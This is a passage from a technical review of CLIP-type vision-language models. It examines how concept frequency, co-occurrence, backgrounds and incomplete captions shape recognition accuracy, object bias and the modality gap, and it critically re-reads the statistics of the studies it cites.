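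Changing only the concept names in the candidate captions can raise accuracy. For example, ImageNet has a class called "cash machine", but "ATM" is about ten times as frequent in LAION. Using the more frequent name for every concept raised average accuracy on eight data sets from 62.6 to 66.0 percent. The gain was largest on the flowers data set, from 68.0 to 76.6 percent, and under one point on ImageNet. Across nine data sets, the rarest fifth of concepts gained 4.4 points and the rest gained 2.1.

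The photographs, the image encoder and the text encoder all stayed the same, so the image embeddings cannot have improved. Some of the apparent failure to recognise rare things arose because the text encoder did not place their rare names near the right images. Frequency may not be the only reason common synonyms work better, because they can also be less misleading. When Parashar and colleagues asked an image generator for a "thorn apple", which is a flower, it drew an apple with thorns. Asking for "Datura", the flower's other name, produced the right plant.

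In a further experiment, they retrieved up to 500 images per concept from LAION-400M and trained a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings of those images and of the concept names. Combining this classifier with the zero-shot one raised accuracy on aircraft types from 18.0 to 29.6 percent. The embeddings were frozen and the images came from the model's own training set, so the embeddings already held distinctions between aircraft that ranking their names had not revealed. Over the nine data sets, however, the rarest fifth of concepts did slightly worse with this method than with the better names alone.

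### Accurate recognition and overused names

A model can reach high accuracy on a common concept either by recognising it well or by applying its name too often. Suppose a test contains 100 photographs of each of 1,000 concepts. One model labels 95 of the labradors correctly but also calls 300 other dogs labradors. Another labels the same 95 correctly and hardly ever uses the word for anything else. Both have 95 percent accuracy on labradors, but the first uses the name almost four times as often as it should. Accuracy per concept, which Udandarao and Parashar report, does not distinguish between the two models.

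*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares how often each ImageNet class appears in the training captions with the model's accuracy on that class and with the number of test images the model assigns to it. The study covers 41 public CLIP models and ordinary classifiers, which learn from a fixed list of labels. The ordinary classifiers assigned too many images to frequent classes. In the CLIP models, a class's frequency was only weakly related to accuracy and had little relation to how many images the model assigned to it.

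The PMI result from the previous section predicts this kind of difference. An ordinary classifier learns $\ln p(y \mid x)$, which equals the PMI plus $\ln p(y)$, so a frequent label has an advantage it would not have in a perfect CLIP model.

Wen and colleagues traced much of the difference to CLIP's list of candidate classes, which changes with each batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from their training set contained only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, whereas an ordinary classifier chooses among all 1,000 at every step. They gave an ordinary classifier a new shortlist at each step, containing the correct labels for the batch and, if there was room, others drawn according to their frequency. Its preference for common labels fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on captions that only named the class. Shorter lists reduced the preference further, and lists of about 100 labels worked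 best overall.

They suggest that a short list of labels keeps rare classes from constantly competing with common ones. Common labels also appear on the list more often as wrong answers, which offsets their advantage, as it does in CLIP's own loss.

More detailed captions and larger training sets also weakened the link between frequency and accuracy. The extreme imbalance of web data made small models more biased, so web data alone did not help. When Wen and colleagues cut the rare classes in a set of 450,000 pairs to one example each, or to none, a CLIP model trained from scratch also failed on those classes. It did much better with a frozen text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned the class names from other data.

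Much of the apparent disagreement between Wen and colleagues' weak correlation and the log-linear trend comes from averaging. Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts of similar frequency and averaged their accuracy, which hides the scatter within each group. When Wen and colleagues averaged their own results this way, rare classes also had lower accuracy on average, but individual rare classes varied enormously. They found 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than ten captions in YFCC-15M, and a CLIP model trained on that dataset reached at least 50 percent accuracy on 12 of them. "Potter's wheel" and "curly-coated retriever" each appeared in one caption, but the model's accuracy was 72 percent on the first and 6 percent on the second.

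ImageNet has many breeds of dog and nothing else much like a potter's wheel, which probably explains the contrast. In models trained on at least 400 million pairs, the classes that failed were well separated from most others, and the models confused them only with a few close neighbours. The effect of frequency was stronger in tests made up entirely of close neighbours, such as species of birds or flowers. A small number of pairs seems to be enough to place a concept in the right region of the embedding space, but often not enough to separate it from the concepts most like it.

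### Changing the mix

All these comparisons leave open whether a different mix of concepts would have produced a different model. Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues tested this in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, a 2026 conference paper. They first built DataConcept, a set of 128 million web image-text pairs, each labelled with the concepts in its image. RAM++ proposed the concepts, and a second network located each one in the image to remove mistakes. The final vocabulary has 12,253 concepts.

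Normally a training program draws each batch at random, so common concepts dominate it. Ghosh and colleagues drew 20,480 pairs at random and kept 4,096 of them, chosen one at a time to balance the concepts. At each step they picked the pair with the highest score

$$
h(i) = \frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{c \in C_i} \left(\frac{t_c - n_c}{t_c} + \frac{1}{F_c}\right)
$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of concepts in image $i$, $t_c$ is the maximum number of times concept $c$ should appear in the batch, $n_c$ is the number of times it already does, and $F_c$ is its count among the 20,480. A concept adds nothing once $n_c$ reaches $t_c$.

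Suppose the limit is 50 for every concept. If dogs appear in 600 of the 20,480 pairs and the batch already has 45 of them, a dog picture scores 5/50 + 1/600, or about 0.10. If newts appear in four pairs and the batch has one, a newt picture scores 49/50 + 1/4, or 1.23, so it goes into the batch first. A picture of a dog with a newt would score the average of the two, 0.67. In an example from the paper, a random batch contained 1,945 different concepts and a balanced batch contained 3,234.

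Every model trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats. Some trained on the original alt text and others on new captions from a vision-language model that was given the concept list.

| Model and captions | ImageNet, random → balanced | Let It Wag!, random → balanced | Average of 25 tests, random → balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, alt text | 17.3 → 21.9% | 5.1 → 7.5% | 28.2 → 30.7% |
| SigLIP, alt text | 17.2 → 24.1% | 5.2 → 7.0% | 26.4 → 30.9% |
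| CLIP, new captions | 21.7 → 26.7% | 5.9 → 7.1% | 33.0 → 35.5% |
| SigLIP, new captions | 28.8 → 34.7% | 6.6 → 7.6% | 38.6 → 41.1% |

Balancing raised accuracy in all four settings, even though it discarded four fifths of each draw and the model trained on the remaining pairs up to five times. The mix of concepts therefore affects accuracy when the data source, the encoder and the number of training samples stay the same. Choosing a fixed subset in advance, with a cap on each concept in the style of Meta's MetaCLIP, helped much less. It raised CLIP's ImageNet score only to 18.2 percent and lowered its average.

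With alt text, CLIP gained 4.6 points on ImageNet and 2.4 on the rare concepts in Let It Wag!, although the second gain is larger relative to the starting score. Balancing also changes the variety of images in a batch and the wrong captions the model compares each image with, among other things, so the experiment does not show how much a single concept would gain from more image-text pairs of its own. It also did not measure whether models overused common names.

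The best mix also depends on the task. For retrieval, where a model finds the caption for an image or the image for a caption, Ghosh and colleagues kept the pairs with the most concepts per image. With alt text, this raised CLIP's score on Flickr photographs from 16.2 to 21.9 percent. The models in these experiments are small and weak by current standards, but the advantage of both methods persisted with ten times as much training.

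Developers of larger systems also balance concepts in their training data. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which describes an open model that answers questions about images, gives each image a weight based on the inverse frequency of its concepts and uses these weights to sample 85 million training images. A CLIP-type model assigns the concepts by finding the names whose embeddings are closest to the image's. Any bias in how close that model places images and names can therefore affect the next model's training data.

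The frequency of a single concept also doesn't account for what else is in the image. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extended the counts to multi-object test images and again found that performance scaled consistently with frequency. Qu and Xie found that accuracy also correlates with how often pairs of concepts occur together.

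## How a concept's usual companions affect its recognition

Objects in photographs seldom appear alone, and their surroundings help identify them. A small grey shape is probably a computer mouse if it is beside a keyboard, but it may be a live mouse if it is in a barn. The PMI result implies that a CLIP-type model should use this kind of evidence, and also shows when it will mislead the model.

### How a companion enters the score

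Take an image $x$ that shows an object $o$ and a companion $a$, which may be a second object or the background. Assume that among images with caption $y$, the look of the object and the look of the companion vary independently. The ratio behind the PMI then splits into parts:

$$
r(x,y) = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)} = \frac{p(o \mid y)\,p(a \mid y)}{p(o,a)}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \mathrm{PMI}(o,y) + \mathrm{PMI}(a,y) + k(x)
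$$

The term $k(x)$ is the same for every caption, so it does not affect the ranking. The companion adds its own PMI with the caption to the score.

Suppose a photograph shows a pale bear on grass, and the bear's appearance is six times as likely under the caption "polar bear" as under "brown bear". In an invented training set, grass appears in 2 percent of polar bear images and 40 percent of brown bear images, so it favours "brown bear" by 20 to 1. The combined odds are 20 to 6 for "brown bear", and a perfect model choosing between the two captions would give it a probability of 77 percent. If the photograph were clear enough for the bear's appearance to favour "polar bear" by 1,000 to 1, the grass would cut the odds to 50 to 1, and the model would answer correctly. Companions should therefore matter most when the object itself is hard to identify.

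This use of context raises accuracy as long as new photographs resemble the training set, where bears on grass are usually brown. Researchers call a companion a spurious feature when it appears with a label in the training data but need not elsewhere.

### Pairs of words and generated images

To test whether accuracy follows the counts, Qu and Xie took the captions of LAION-400M, removed function words, reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms and kept the 21,718 that appeared more than 10,000 times. They then computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of pairs of these words, including pairs that never appear in the same caption.

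The GenPairs test set is built from 200,000 word pairs that span the whole range of pointwise mutual information (PMI). In each pair, one word names an ImageNet class and the other names something else that a picture can show. A language model wrote a caption containing both words, and the image generator Flux.1-dev produced an image from the caption. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified each image into one of the ImageNet classes. It recognised a banana on a breakfast table, but it labelled a rifle with a blueberry muffin on its stock as "Dutch oven" and a nautilus shell on a corral fence as "night snake".

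Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5 percent of images with the highest PMI than for the 5 percent with the lowest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Averaging the PMI over all the word pairs in a caption, instead of using just the key pair, gave a correlation of 0.99 and a gap of 18 points. Among four models of different sizes trained on the same data, the gap was only slightly smaller in the largest (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8 points).

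### Reading the correlation

A correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy cannot hold for single images. The model labels each image either correctly or incorrectly, so a correlation that high would require it to fail on almost every image below some level of PMI and succeed on almost every image above it. Accuracy would then differ by close to 100 points between the lowest and highest PMI. Assuming that PMI follows a bell curve, that accuracy rises linearly with it, and that about half the answers are right, a gap of 14 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 for single images. PMI would then explain about half a percent of the variation in which images the model gets right.

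The correlation of 0.97 must come from grouping images with similar PMI and correlating PMI with each group's average accuracy. Qu and Xie do not state how they formed these groups. If there were 20 groups of 10,000 images each, chance would move each group's accuracy by only about half a point, so almost any steady trend would give a correlation near 1. The 0.97 is evidence that accuracy rises steadily with PMI, and the size of that rise is 14 points.

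The constant shift in Qu and Xie's PMI values is large. For two words with counts $n_1$ and $n_2$ that share $n_{12}$ of $N$ captions, in a vocabulary of $V$ words, the ratio inside the logarithm is

$$
\frac{n_{12}\big/\binom{V}{2}}{(n_1/V)(n_2/V)} \approx \frac{2\,n_{12}}{n_1 n_2}
\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad
\frac{N\,n_{12}}{n_1 n_2}
$$

With 400 million captions and natural logarithms, this lowers every PMI by about 19.1, so a pair that appears together as often as chance predicts has a PMI near −19. The examples in Qu and Xie run from −16.3 to −23.9, which fits this estimate. "Breakfast" and "banana", at −17.9, share a caption roughly three times as often as chance predicts. "Cable" and "speaker", at −19.1, are listed as a high-PMI pair but appear together about as often as chance predicts. "Butter" and "speaker", at −23.8, appear together about a hundredth as often as that. Much of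 the gap may therefore be between very unusual pairs and ordinary ones, not only between very unusual pairs and close companions.

PMI also still depends on word frequencies, even though it divides by them. Among pairs that never share a caption, pairs of the most common words get the lowest PMI, because they would be expected to co-occur most often by chance. Common concepts are usually easier to recognise, so this dependence should, if anything, weaken the trend.

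The image generator is a greater source of doubt. Flux.1-dev was also trained on captioned images, and it may draw an unusual pairing, such as a rifle with a muffin, less convincingly than a common one, such as a banana at breakfast. Poor images could then explain some of CLIP's errors on GenPairs. Qu and Xie acknowledge this risk.

### Pasting companions into real photographs

A second test, ImageNet-Paste, uses real photographs of the main object. Qu and Xie generated companions on a white background, cut them out and pasted them at random places onto ImageNet photographs, with each cut-out at most a tenth of the size of the photograph. For every class they chose companions with a range of PMIs. The correlation between PMI and accuracy fell to 0.75, but accuracy still differed by 10 points between the images in the top and bottom 5 percent of PMI.

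The main object comes from a real photograph, so poor drawing of it cannot explain this result. The correlation is smaller, but the effect may not be much weaker, since fewer or noisier groups would also lower the correlation. Pasting an object into the test image changes the image directly, so it shows that an added object can change the model's answer. The evidence linking this effect to the training data is still correlational, because nobody trained a second model on captions in which rifles and muffins often appear together.

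Qu and Xie trained CLIP further on ImageNet photographs with pasted objects. The gap on new pasted images shrank from 10 points to 1. On GenPairs, however, this training changed the relation between PMI and accuracy barely more than the same training on unedited photographs did. One possible explanation is that the model learned to ignore small cut-outs with sharp edges, which would not help it with scenes where the companion object naturally belongs. Qu and Xie suggest that the two tests may measure different aspects of the model.

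### From CLIP to models that answer questions

LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about images by passing the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model. Qu and Xie trained a version whose CLIP encoder had been trained on LAION-400M, so they could compare its answers with known captions. They averaged the PMI over all word pairs in each question and its correct answer.

| Image encoder and questions | Correlation | Accuracy gap |
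|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, questions about text in images | 0.70 | 15 points |
| LAION-400M, open-ended questions | 0.62 | 15 points |
| LAION-400M, yes/no questions | 0.80 | 4 points |
| OpenAI, questions about text in images | 0.76 | 10 points |
| OpenAI, open-ended questions | 0.73 | 13 points |

The counts from LAION predicted accuracy about as well when the encoder came from OpenAI, whose training data are secret. This suggests that the same things tend to appear together in both data sets. But the language model has learned from text alone which words go together, so it may do better on questions about familiar combinations whatever the image encoder supplies. The table therefore does not separate CLIP's contribution from the language model's.

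LLaVA also said "yes" more often when the words in a question had a high PMI, with a correlation of 0.77. Qu and Xie interpret this as a drift towards "yes" regardless of what the image shows. But they measured it only on questions whose correct answer is "yes", where a model that recognises familiar combinations better would show the same pattern. Questions whose correct answer is "no" would separate the two explanations, because a drift would make LLaVA wrong more often on those when the PMI is high.

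### Animals against unusual backgrounds

For many things, the background is what appears with them most often. An older test called Waterbirds uses images of cut-out birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, so that only the surroundings change. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 percent on land. It correctly classified 99.1 percent of landbirds on land and 90.5 percent on water.

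In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test from natural photographs. They collected 300 to 800 pictures per animal from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings, and labelled each background by hand. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified the pictures. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5 percent between backgrounds, they put the pictures with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The resulting data set, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

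The model recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 percent on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8 percent against the sky to 41.8 percent in trees. Accuracy over the whole set fell by 30 points.

Part of that drop comes from the method, because sorting photographs by a model's own accuracy produces a gap for that model, some of it due to chance or to differences in pose and distance. The drops for other models are more informative, and for CLIP models they ranged from about 9 to 24 points. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did better, which Wang and colleagues took as evidence that CLIP has its own spurious features. They also repeated the selection with a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier instead of CLIP and called the result CounterAnimal-I.

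| Model | Drop on CounterAnimal | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selected CounterAnimal) | 30.2 points | 19.7 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 23.5 points | 19.8 points |
| ImageNet classifier, ViT-B/32 | 15.5 points | 22.9 points |
| ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50 (selected CounterAnimal-I) | 15.4 points | 27.7 points |

Each kind of model did worse on the photographs selected using models of its own kind. CounterAnimal therefore suggests that CLIP and ordinary classifiers rely on different backgrounds, but it does not show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more. The difference would be expected if the models picked up the companions in different training data, although they also learn in different ways. Other comparisons disagree about which is more robust. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022)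 added noise to different parts of images and found contrastively trained models relatively less sensitive to the foreground. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious features than linear classifiers.

More data of the same sort helped little. Among models of the same size (ViT-L/14), the drop was 17.6 points for the one trained on LAION-400M and 16.0 for the one trained on the two billion pairs of LAION-2B. It was 9.4 points with DataComp-1B and 10.2 with DFN-2B, which are more strictly filtered. The drop was also smaller in larger models, falling from 24.2 points in the smallest model trained on LAION-2B to 10.6 in the largest.

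### Do the backgrounds come from the training data?

Wang and colleagues looked for a link to the data by searching LAION-5B, a larger successor of LAION-400M, for each animal's name and counting the backgrounds in the hundred closest matches. For polar bears they found snow 17 times and grass once. The easy background was more common than the hard one for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Seven animals were exceptions, such as the arctic fox, with 23 pictures on snow and 26 on grass, and one was a tie. The agreement is good, but the evidence is weak because many counts are tiny and the closest matches to a name are not a random sample of its pictures.

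Wang and colleagues changed the training data themselves, using a set of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. In training, each kind appeared on its own colour 80 percent of the time. In the test, the objects appeared on other kinds' colours. Before training on this set, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model scored 73.1 percent on images like those in the training set and 71.2 percent with the colours switched. After training with the contrastive loss, it scored 97.9 and 21.0 percent. A smaller model fell from 95.7 to 0.8 percent when the colours were switched. Guessing would give 11 percent, so the smaller model was mostly following the background.

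This is direct evidence that changing which things appear together in the training pairs changes which feature the model relies on. Naming the colour in the caption, as in "a photo of a dog in a red background", did not help, and the ViT-B/16 model scored only 1.7 percent when the colours were switched. Ordinary supervised training did about as badly, at 1.3 percent, so the problem is not specific to the contrastive loss. However, the correlation was far stronger and simpler than most on the web, and the experiment started from pretrained models instead of training from scratch.

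### An objection to CounterAnimal

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue that the cause of a drop in accuracy cannot be identified from the drop alone. They group image patches that CLIP represents similarly, hide one group at a time and measure how much the image's similarity to the predicted label falls. If the regions whose removal lowers the similarity most lie outside the animal, they count the error as background-driven.

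One CLIP model mislabelled 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attributed only 6.2 and 7.3 percent of those errors to the background. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0 percent of the easy photographs and 3.4 percent of the hard ones, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as when it labelled a jaguar "cheetah" while its attention was on the animal. Some animals, such as flamingos, also stood in different poses in the two groups.

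Differences in pose and distance are a weakness of CounterAnimal, but the low share of background-driven errors does not show that backgrounds rarely cause errors. The method identifies what made the wrong label score high, but not what made it score higher than the right one. A spotted animal strongly supports both "jaguar" and "cheetah". If the grass behind a jaguar makes "cheetah" score higher, hiding the animal will still lower the "cheetah" score more than hiding the grass, and the method will attribute the error to the animal. In the bear example above, the bear could likewise account for most of both scores while the grass determines which is higher.

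Agarwal and colleagues controlled the background more directly in their own data set, COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but it hardly changed for three classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others. The share of background-driven errors rose to 15.6 percent. It roughly doubled again when they made the objects smaller, which fits the prediction that companions matter more when the object provides less evidence. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the editing, which can alter the object as well as its surroundings.

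They also compared 18 models. Among four models of the same design, each trained on a different dataset (OpenAI's, LAION-2B, DataComp-1B or DFN-2B), the share of errors driven by background ranged only from 15.7 to 17.1 percent. Filtering made much less difference here than on CounterAnimal. All four datasets come from the web and may share most of their usual backgrounds.

### Why CLIP may call a lemon purple

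CLIP can also attribute a companion's properties to the object. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed CLIP pictures of two fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background and had it choose a caption giving the colour of one. For a lemon beside an aubergine, the captions read "In this picture, the color of the lemon is", followed by red, yellow, purple, green or orange. With a single object in the picture, CLIP chose the right colour 92.9 percent of the time. With two, it chose the right colour 1.1 percent of the time and the other object's colour 93.2 percent of the time.

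Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time, so CLIP was using the colours in the picture but attaching them to the wrong object. Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. They suggest that CLIP treats the picture and the caption as two unordered collections of concepts and gives a higher score to the caption that covers more of the picture. "Lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "yellow" covers nothing new. "Purple" goes with aubergines, so "purple lemon" covers both objects.

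They measured the bias with a score based on how often the model names the right colour ($A$) and the other object's colour ($A^*$):

$$
\mathrm{CAB} = \frac{A^* - A + 1}{2}
$$

A score of 1 means the model always picks the other object's colour, 0 means it always picks the correct one, and 0.5 means it picks each equally often. CLIP scored 0.96.

If the explanation is right, breaking the usual link between objects and colours should remove the bias. Yamada and colleagues tested this with generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a red lemon beside a green aubergine. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar test on a larger OpenCLIP model, with different pictures and captions.

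| Model | Usual colours: right / other object's | Unusual colours: right / other object's |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (Yamada and colleagues) | 1.1% / 93.2% | 43.6% / 51.7% |
| The same CLIP with added layers, trained on questions | 35.2% / 9.4% | 21.6% / 7.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (Fathi and colleagues) | 11.2% / 86.7% | 61.9% / 36.1% |

When the objects had unusual colours, the original CLIP chose almost evenly between the two colours in the picture. The learned association therefore explains why it so consistently chose the wrong colour earlier, but not why it cannot tell which object has which colour. OpenCLIP was usually right, but chose the other object's colour in over a third of cases.

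The added layers in the middle row let the model compare image and text in more detail, and Yamada and colleagues trained them on a large set of questions about photographs. The bias fell sharply when objects had their usual colours, but when the colours were unusual, the model mostly chose a colour that was not in the picture. It had apparently learned which colours objects usually have, so it still relied on co-occurrence, though of a different kind.

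The bias extends beyond fruit. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's mistakes on questions about colour in ordinary photographs and attributed about 50 to this bias. They also found it for parts of objects, such as wheels and leaves, and Fathi and colleagues found it for material, shape, size and temperature.

The training objective matters as well as the data. BLIP, a model trained with several objectives, scored 0.90 when it compared embeddings as CLIP does and 0.52 when it judged captions by how likely it was to generate them. OFA, which learned only by generating text, scored 0.11, although it differs from CLIP in other ways. Fathi and colleagues tested a classifier that picks the caption that best helps an image generator reconstruct the picture. It used the same text encoder as their OpenCLIP model but scored 0.71 with usual colours, while OpenCLIP scored 0.88.

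CLIP's embeddings contain information about which property belongs to which object, but its rankings don't reflect it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that the problem arises between images and texts, not within either. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that the embedding of a scene with two objects is close to the sum of one vector for each object. A "red cube" vector differs from the sum of "red" and "cube" enough for a probe to recover which colour belongs to which shape. The image and text encoders seem to build these vectors differently, so the two do not match reliably. When Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial scenes, the models learned to match objects with their properties, even in new combinations, once the training data covered enough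 of the possible combinations.

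## Why objects outweigh attributes in the embedding

In most CLIP-type models, photographs of a red car and a blue car tend to lie closer together than photographs of a red car and a red horse. The kind of object shown affects an image's embedding more than the object's colour or other attributes do, a tendency called object bias. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue that a feature's weight depends on how likely a caption is to mention it when the image shows it. They tested and rejected the more obvious explanation, that object bias arises because captions contain more object words than attribute words.

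### Encoding an image without its caption

A photograph of a car for sale shows the car's colour, its dents, the street and the weather, while the caption may just read "used car". Schrodi and colleagues call this information imbalance. The text encoder can encode everything in the caption, because the image probably shows it. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it cannot pick out the features the caption mentions. On average, it will match captions best by giving most weight to the features that captions usually mention.

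A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the vectors for "car" and "red" are at right angles, a caption that mentions only the car lies on the "car" vector, and a caption that mentions both lies halfway between the two. If captions mention the colour with probability $q$, and the image lies at an angle $\theta$ from "car" towards "red", its average cosine with its captions is

$$
(1-q)\cos\theta + q\cos(45^\circ-\theta)
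$$

The best angle is 45 degrees if captions always mention the colour, 22.5 degrees if half of them do, and only about 8.5 degrees if a fifth do. The photograph is equally red in all three cases. (This leaves out the effect of mismatched pairs.)

### Measuring object bias

Researchers had inferred object bias from poor results on attribute tasks, but those tasks may simply be harder. Schrodi and colleagues therefore measured it directly from the embeddings, with a score they call the matching object attribute distance (MOAD):

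$$
\mathrm{MOAD} = \frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left(s_o^+ - s_o^-\right) - \frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\left(s_a^+ - s_a^-\right)
$$

$O$ is the set of objects and $A$ is the set of attributes. For an object $o$, $s_o^+$ is the average cosine similarity between different images that show it, and $s_o^-$ is the average cosine similarity between images that show it and images that do not. The attribute terms are defined the same way. A positive score means that sharing an object increases the similarity between two images more than sharing an attribute does.

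Suppose that, among images of a red car, a blue car, a red horse and a blue horse, the cosine is 0.7 for two images with the same object, 0.6 for two with the same colour, and 0.4 for two that share neither. The two cars have a cosine of 0.7, and pairs of a car and a horse average 0.5, so the object difference is 0.2. The two red images have a cosine of 0.6, and pairs of a red and a blue image average 0.55, so the colour difference is 0.05. MOAD is half of 0.2 minus half of 0.05, or 0.075. If the 0.7 and the 0.6 were swapped, MOAD would be −0.075.

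Most of the 98 pretrained models that Schrodi and colleagues examined had a positive score. The bias was smaller in models trained on large data sets than in those trained on at most 140 million pairs. It had no clear relation to how well a model recognised attributes, and models that recognised objects better usually recognised attributes better too. An attribute can evidently have a small effect on the embedding and still be recognisable.

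### Common words and likely words

In LAION-2B captions, attribute words are more common than object words, at least for the word lists that Schrodi and colleagues used. They nevertheless found a bias towards objects, whereas overall word frequency would predict a bias towards attributes.

To separate frequency from the chance of a mention, the experimenters made a synthetic data set of handwritten digits with five attributes: colour, size, stroke thickness, swellings and fractures. The digit serves as the object. Captions are strings of words such as "swelling-thickening-6-red", so the experimenters could change what the captions mentioned without changing the images.

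In one experiment, five models were each trained on captions that always mentioned one chosen feature plus another picked at random. Every model was biased towards the feature its captions always mentioned, whether that was colour, thickness or something else, so the bias does not come from anything inherent in digits or objects.

In another experiment, every caption named the digit, and captions mentioned the attributes steadily more often across four conditions. The table uses size as an example. Half the digits are large and half are small, so the chance that a caption mentions size can be calculated from the word frequencies.

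| Condition | Captions with a given digit | Captions with a given size word | Chance that the caption mentions size | Object bias (MOAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.34 to 0.41 |
| B | 10% | 23% | 47% | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| C | 10% | 37% | 73% | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| D | 10% | 50% | 100% | 0.14 to 0.22 |

The models strongly favoured digits in condition A, where all words were equally common, and still favoured them in B, C and D, where every attribute word was more common than any digit. A word's overall frequency therefore does not determine the salience of the thing it names. The bias was smallest when captions always mentioned everything, which supports the explanation that the bias comes from what captions mention.

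Some bias remained even in condition D, where captions mention digits and attributes equally reliably. PMI may explain why. A digit word fits a tenth of the images, so its PMI with an image of that digit is ln 10, or 2.3. A size word fits half of them, so its PMI with a matching image is ln 2, or 0.69, however often captions mention size. Because the loss is averaged over all captions, the gain from encoding size is roughly 0.69 times the share of captions that mention it. This gain is about 0.14 in condition A and 0.69 in D, while the gain from encoding the digit is about 2.3 in both.

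These models had embeddings of only 12 to 18 numbers, so there would be little room for features with small gains. The same estimate fits the five models in the other experiment. When every caption mentions swelling and a fifth mention the digit, the estimated gain is 0.69 for swelling and 0.46 for the digit. Salience thus seems to depend on both how finely a feature divides the images and how often captions mention it.

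### The modality gap

In most CLIP-type models, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Schrodi and colleagues found that just two of an embedding's dimensions were enough to tell images from texts, and they attribute the gap to information imbalance as well.

If an image encoder cannot predict what a caption will mention, there is a limit to how high the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings can rise. Training can still reduce the loss by lowering the similarity of mismatched pairs. Each mismatched pair contains an image and a text, so the image and text embeddings move apart.

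When Schrodi and colleagues increased the number of attributes in the digit captions from one to five, the modality gap and the object bias shrank and accuracy rose. They also trained three CLIP models on CC-12M, using complete captions for one, a random half of each caption for another and a random quarter for the third. The gap was larger when less of the caption remained. They did not report object bias for these three models, so the causal evidence on object bias comes from the digit experiment.

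An earlier explanation, from *Mind the Gap* (2022), is that image and text embeddings start apart and contrastive training preserves the gap. An untrained network places all its inputs in a narrow cone, and different random starting weights give a different cone. But with complete captions, the digit models closed a large initial gap, so training does not always preserve it.

A gap can also open during training between encoders that start without one. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, and Schrodi and colleagues repeated its main experiment with two image encoders that started with identical weights. When both encoders received the same image, the distance between their average embeddings grew from 0 to 0.058. When random cropping altered one of the images in half the pairs, the distance grew to 0.265.

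Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, give the loss a larger role. They too started two image encoders with identical weights and trained them on pairs of altered copies of handwritten digits. The distance between the encoders' average embeddings reached 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01 but only 0.07 at 0.09, although the pairs came from the same source.

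According to their analysis, errors that a model cannot avoid greatly increase its loss when the temperature is low. The model can reduce this loss by making all its scores more alike, which pushes the texts into a tight cluster far from the image. Incomplete captions plausibly cause such errors, so the two explanations are compatible. CLIP's temperature falls to about 0.01 in training, which is low enough for the effect to be strong.

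Mager and colleagues also showed that the gap can shrink without better captions, so a small gap doesn't prove that captions are complete. They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP with a loss that also treats some pairs of images, and some pairs of texts, as mismatches. This gave a gap of 0.12 and ImageNet accuracy of 54.0 percent, compared with 0.88 and 51.9 percent after fine-tuning with the usual loss.

The modality gap also has little effect on what a model ranks first. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove that if all captions move by the same vector, at right angles to the differences between them, every image keeps the same nearest caption. When they closed the gap this way in real models, accuracy stayed the same and the answers became less sensitive to noise in the embeddings. Object bias differs in this respect because it concerns distances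 between images.

### Written text in images

Captions sometimes repeat words visible in the image, such as the title on a book cover. If mentions determine salience, this should teach a model to give weight to written text. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion LAION-2B images. They found text in 55 percent of them, and a third of all images contained at least one word from their caption. About 15 percent of caption words appeared in the image, or 30 percent counting near matches.

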